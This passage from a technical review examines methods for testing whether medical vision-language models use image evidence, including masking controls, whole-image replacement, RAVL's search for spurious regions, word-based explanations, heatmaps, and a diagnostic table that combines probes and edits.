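| Probe on RAD-DINO | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 59.5 |

The corner of an X-ray usually contains little anatomy, so covering it is too weak a control. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the effect beyond the control falls from 7.7 points to 4.0 when the control covers a comparable position instead.

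The probe's results show why a small change after masking doesn't prove neglect. Its answers depended on the image, since swapping in an X-ray with the opposite label changed 59.5% of the correct ones, while swapping in another patient's X-ray with the same label changed 17.7%. But hiding the marked region changed only 6.3%. The rest of the image may have contained enough evidence for the probe to give the same answer. The probe also answered "yes" to 76.6% of questions when the image was pure noise, so removing evidence may not have been enough to make it answer "no".

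*When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) describes a way to check for artefacts. Its model was trained on images with blacked-out regions, but the test filled the marked region from the surrounding pixels instead. The correct answer's lead still fell much further than in two comparison models, by 0.42 and 0.46 on the paper's scale. Filling a region of the same shape elsewhere had almost no effect (−0.03). This makes it unlikely that the model was merely detecting black boxes, although the 381 test questions came from only 23 groups of images.

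In generative models, the prompt can also affect the result. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) hid the main lesion in 200 skin images, and MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases. When the prompt asked for a description first, the model declined to diagnose in 72% of cases instead of 12%.

### Replacing the whole image

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced the entire image and kept the question the same. Their main test used 400 questions, 100 from each of four medical benchmarks. All four systems are generative: Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. The table shows accuracy (%) with the real image, with its patches shuffled, with a plain grey image, and with no image:

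| Model | Real | Shuffled | Grey | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 34.5 |
| Fine-tuned on text questions | 56.3 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| Fine-tuned on image questions | 58.8 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

The version trained on image questions lost only 4 points without an image. (The paper's text describes it as doing best without one, but the results show otherwise.) Lotfinia and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which a language model with no image scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present. That was better than every multimodal model whose answers depended on the image.

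CORAL's training rewarded it for giving a different answer when a similar-looking image replaced the real one. Its accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the original model's (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5). The share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. But shuffling the images left its answer unchanged 69.8% of the time, up from 51.8%, so the training didn't clearly make it more dependent on the image. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge some overlap between the training and test benchmarks.

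In a separate test, swapping in a similar image lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. This gap probably exaggerates how much less the models use the image on medical benchmarks. The researchers replaced each image with the one that had the highest CLIP similarity among those whose own question had a different answer. The replacement may still show what the original question asks about. Cosine similarities in the training pairs went up to 1.00, so some replacements may even have been the same image with another question.

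For a contrastive model, one could replace the X-ray with one that differs in a single finding and directly compare the two images' similarities to the report. It is hard to find two patients who differ in nothing else, so this test requires many pairs matched on the other findings.

### Finding regions tied to the wrong label

All these tests require someone to choose the finding or cue in advance. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, describe a method that searches for misleading image regions in a contrastive model. It needs images with class labels but no labels for the cues:

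1. Classify each image with a zero-shot score, then divide it into regions and embed each region.
2. Group similar regions into clusters, which might correspond to chest drains or metal clips.
3. For each cluster and label, compare accuracy on images that contain such a region, $p_{\text{in}}$, with accuracy on those that don't, $p_{\text{out}}$.
4. Look at the errors on labels for which the region lowers accuracy. Keep the cluster only if, for at least one label, it contains the region that best matches the wrong answer in at least 25% of these errors.
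5. Rank the remaining clusters by the sum over labels of the absolute value of

$$G = \frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}})$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of images in the two groups. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumothoraces in 80 patients with a drain and 60% in 20 patients without one. The weight is then 0.4 and $G$ is 0.12. With 50 patients in each group, it would be 0.30. The weighting avoids false alarms from small groups, but it can also hide a serious failure in one.

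Varma and colleagues tested the method on 654 fine-tuned models that had learned a planted correlation. On average, 61.8% of the ten top-ranked regions contained the planted cue. Their headline comparison is with a "closest baseline" of 21.2%, which is the score of a random ranking. For the strongest correlations, the method reached 91.1% and the best earlier method reached 42.0%. For these tests, they supplied the true outlines of the objects, which would not be available for most X-rays.

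The method also found cues that nobody had planted. PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, was 15.3 points more accurate on enlarged hearts when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible. The clips may not have caused the difference, since patients X-rayed with clips may differ in other ways. Hiding the clips would test whether they did. The method forms clusters from the model's own embeddings, so it is better suited to detecting cues that a model overuses than findings it has failed to learn.

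### Explaining a classifier with words

Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, tested a method that describes what separates two groups of images. It trains a linear classifier on the image embeddings and then approximates the classifier's weights, $\beta$, with a weighted sum of word vectors:

$$\beta \approx \sum_k c_k u_k$$

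For example, a large positive $c_k$ for "globular" would suggest that a globular shape counts as evidence for an enlarged heart. The researchers applied this method to two contrastive models, CLIP and UniMedCLIP, using chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart.

The researchers first made the X-rays in one group blurred or brighter. The weight for "blurred" rose in CLIP's explanation, while UniMedCLIP's explanation barely changed. Both explanations reflected the change in brightness. They then changed the proportions of men and women so that men were increasingly likely to have an enlarged heart. The weights for "male" and "female" didn't follow this change in either model.

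The classifier may not have used the patient's sex, in which case there was nothing to detect. But Bertolini and colleagues think a mismatch between images and words is more likely. The images that the method selected as typical of "male" and "female" corresponded poorly to the patients' recorded sex. A linear probe for sex would help distinguish the two explanations.

A mismatch would be a serious problem when looking for neglected content. If a model encodes nodules in a direction that no word vector covers, the word-based explanation will leave nodules out. The method is therefore least reliable for findings that the model encodes but doesn't match to text.

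### Heatmaps and redundant evidence

Heatmaps show which parts of an image receive attention or resemble a phrase, but not what causes a match. Bertolini and colleagues found that CLIP's maps for "male" and "female" on the same X-ray were almost identical. Similarly, the patches around a nodule might resemble "nodule" and "no nodule" equally. The map for "nodule" would then highlight the right place and pass a test of pointing accuracy, even though those patches would not help the model choose between the two prompts.

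Redundancy causes the opposite problem, because editing a finding can have little effect even when the model uses it. A full report may mention a nodule in both the findings section and the impression, so deleting one mention leaves the other. Editing every mention at once avoids this. On the image side, 176 of the 452 cases from Lotfinia and colleagues had at least one other marked box that stayed visible when one was hidden. In cases with a single box, hiding it changed 37.6% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, compared with 29.8% across all cases. For Qwen3-VL-32B, however, the share was lower in single-box cases (13.3%) than across all cases (17.5%), so the extra boxes don't explain all the small effects.

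### Combining probes and edits

The table below assumes that a supervised baseline detects the finding well. "Probe" means a linear probe on $v$, tested within strata to rule out correlated findings as the explanation for its result. A text edit has an effect if it lowers the similarity more for X-rays with the finding than for those without, and by more than the control does. An image edit has an effect if it reduces the original report's lead in similarity over the edited report by more than its control does.

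| Probe | Text edit | Image edit | Likely diagnosis | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Effect | Effect | The match uses the finding | Try other wordings |
| High | Effect | No effect | The match uses a related cue or evidence outside the hidden region | Hide the cue too, or test patients without it |
| High | Effect only when all mentions change | Effect | The match uses the finding, and the report repeats it | Edit all mentions together |
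| High | No effect, and the text vector moves no more than with the control | No effect | The text encoder misses the edit | Delete the finding or use an affirmative wording |
| High | No effect, although the text vector moves | No effect | The finding is encoded but not matched to text | Test several prompts and wordings |
| No better than an untrained encoder | No effect | No effect | The finding is not encoded in a linear form | Try a nonlinear probe and the layer before the projection |
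| No better than an untrained encoder | Effect | Either | The probe is unreliable, because the similarity is itself a linear function of $v$ | Train the probe on more labelled X-rays |
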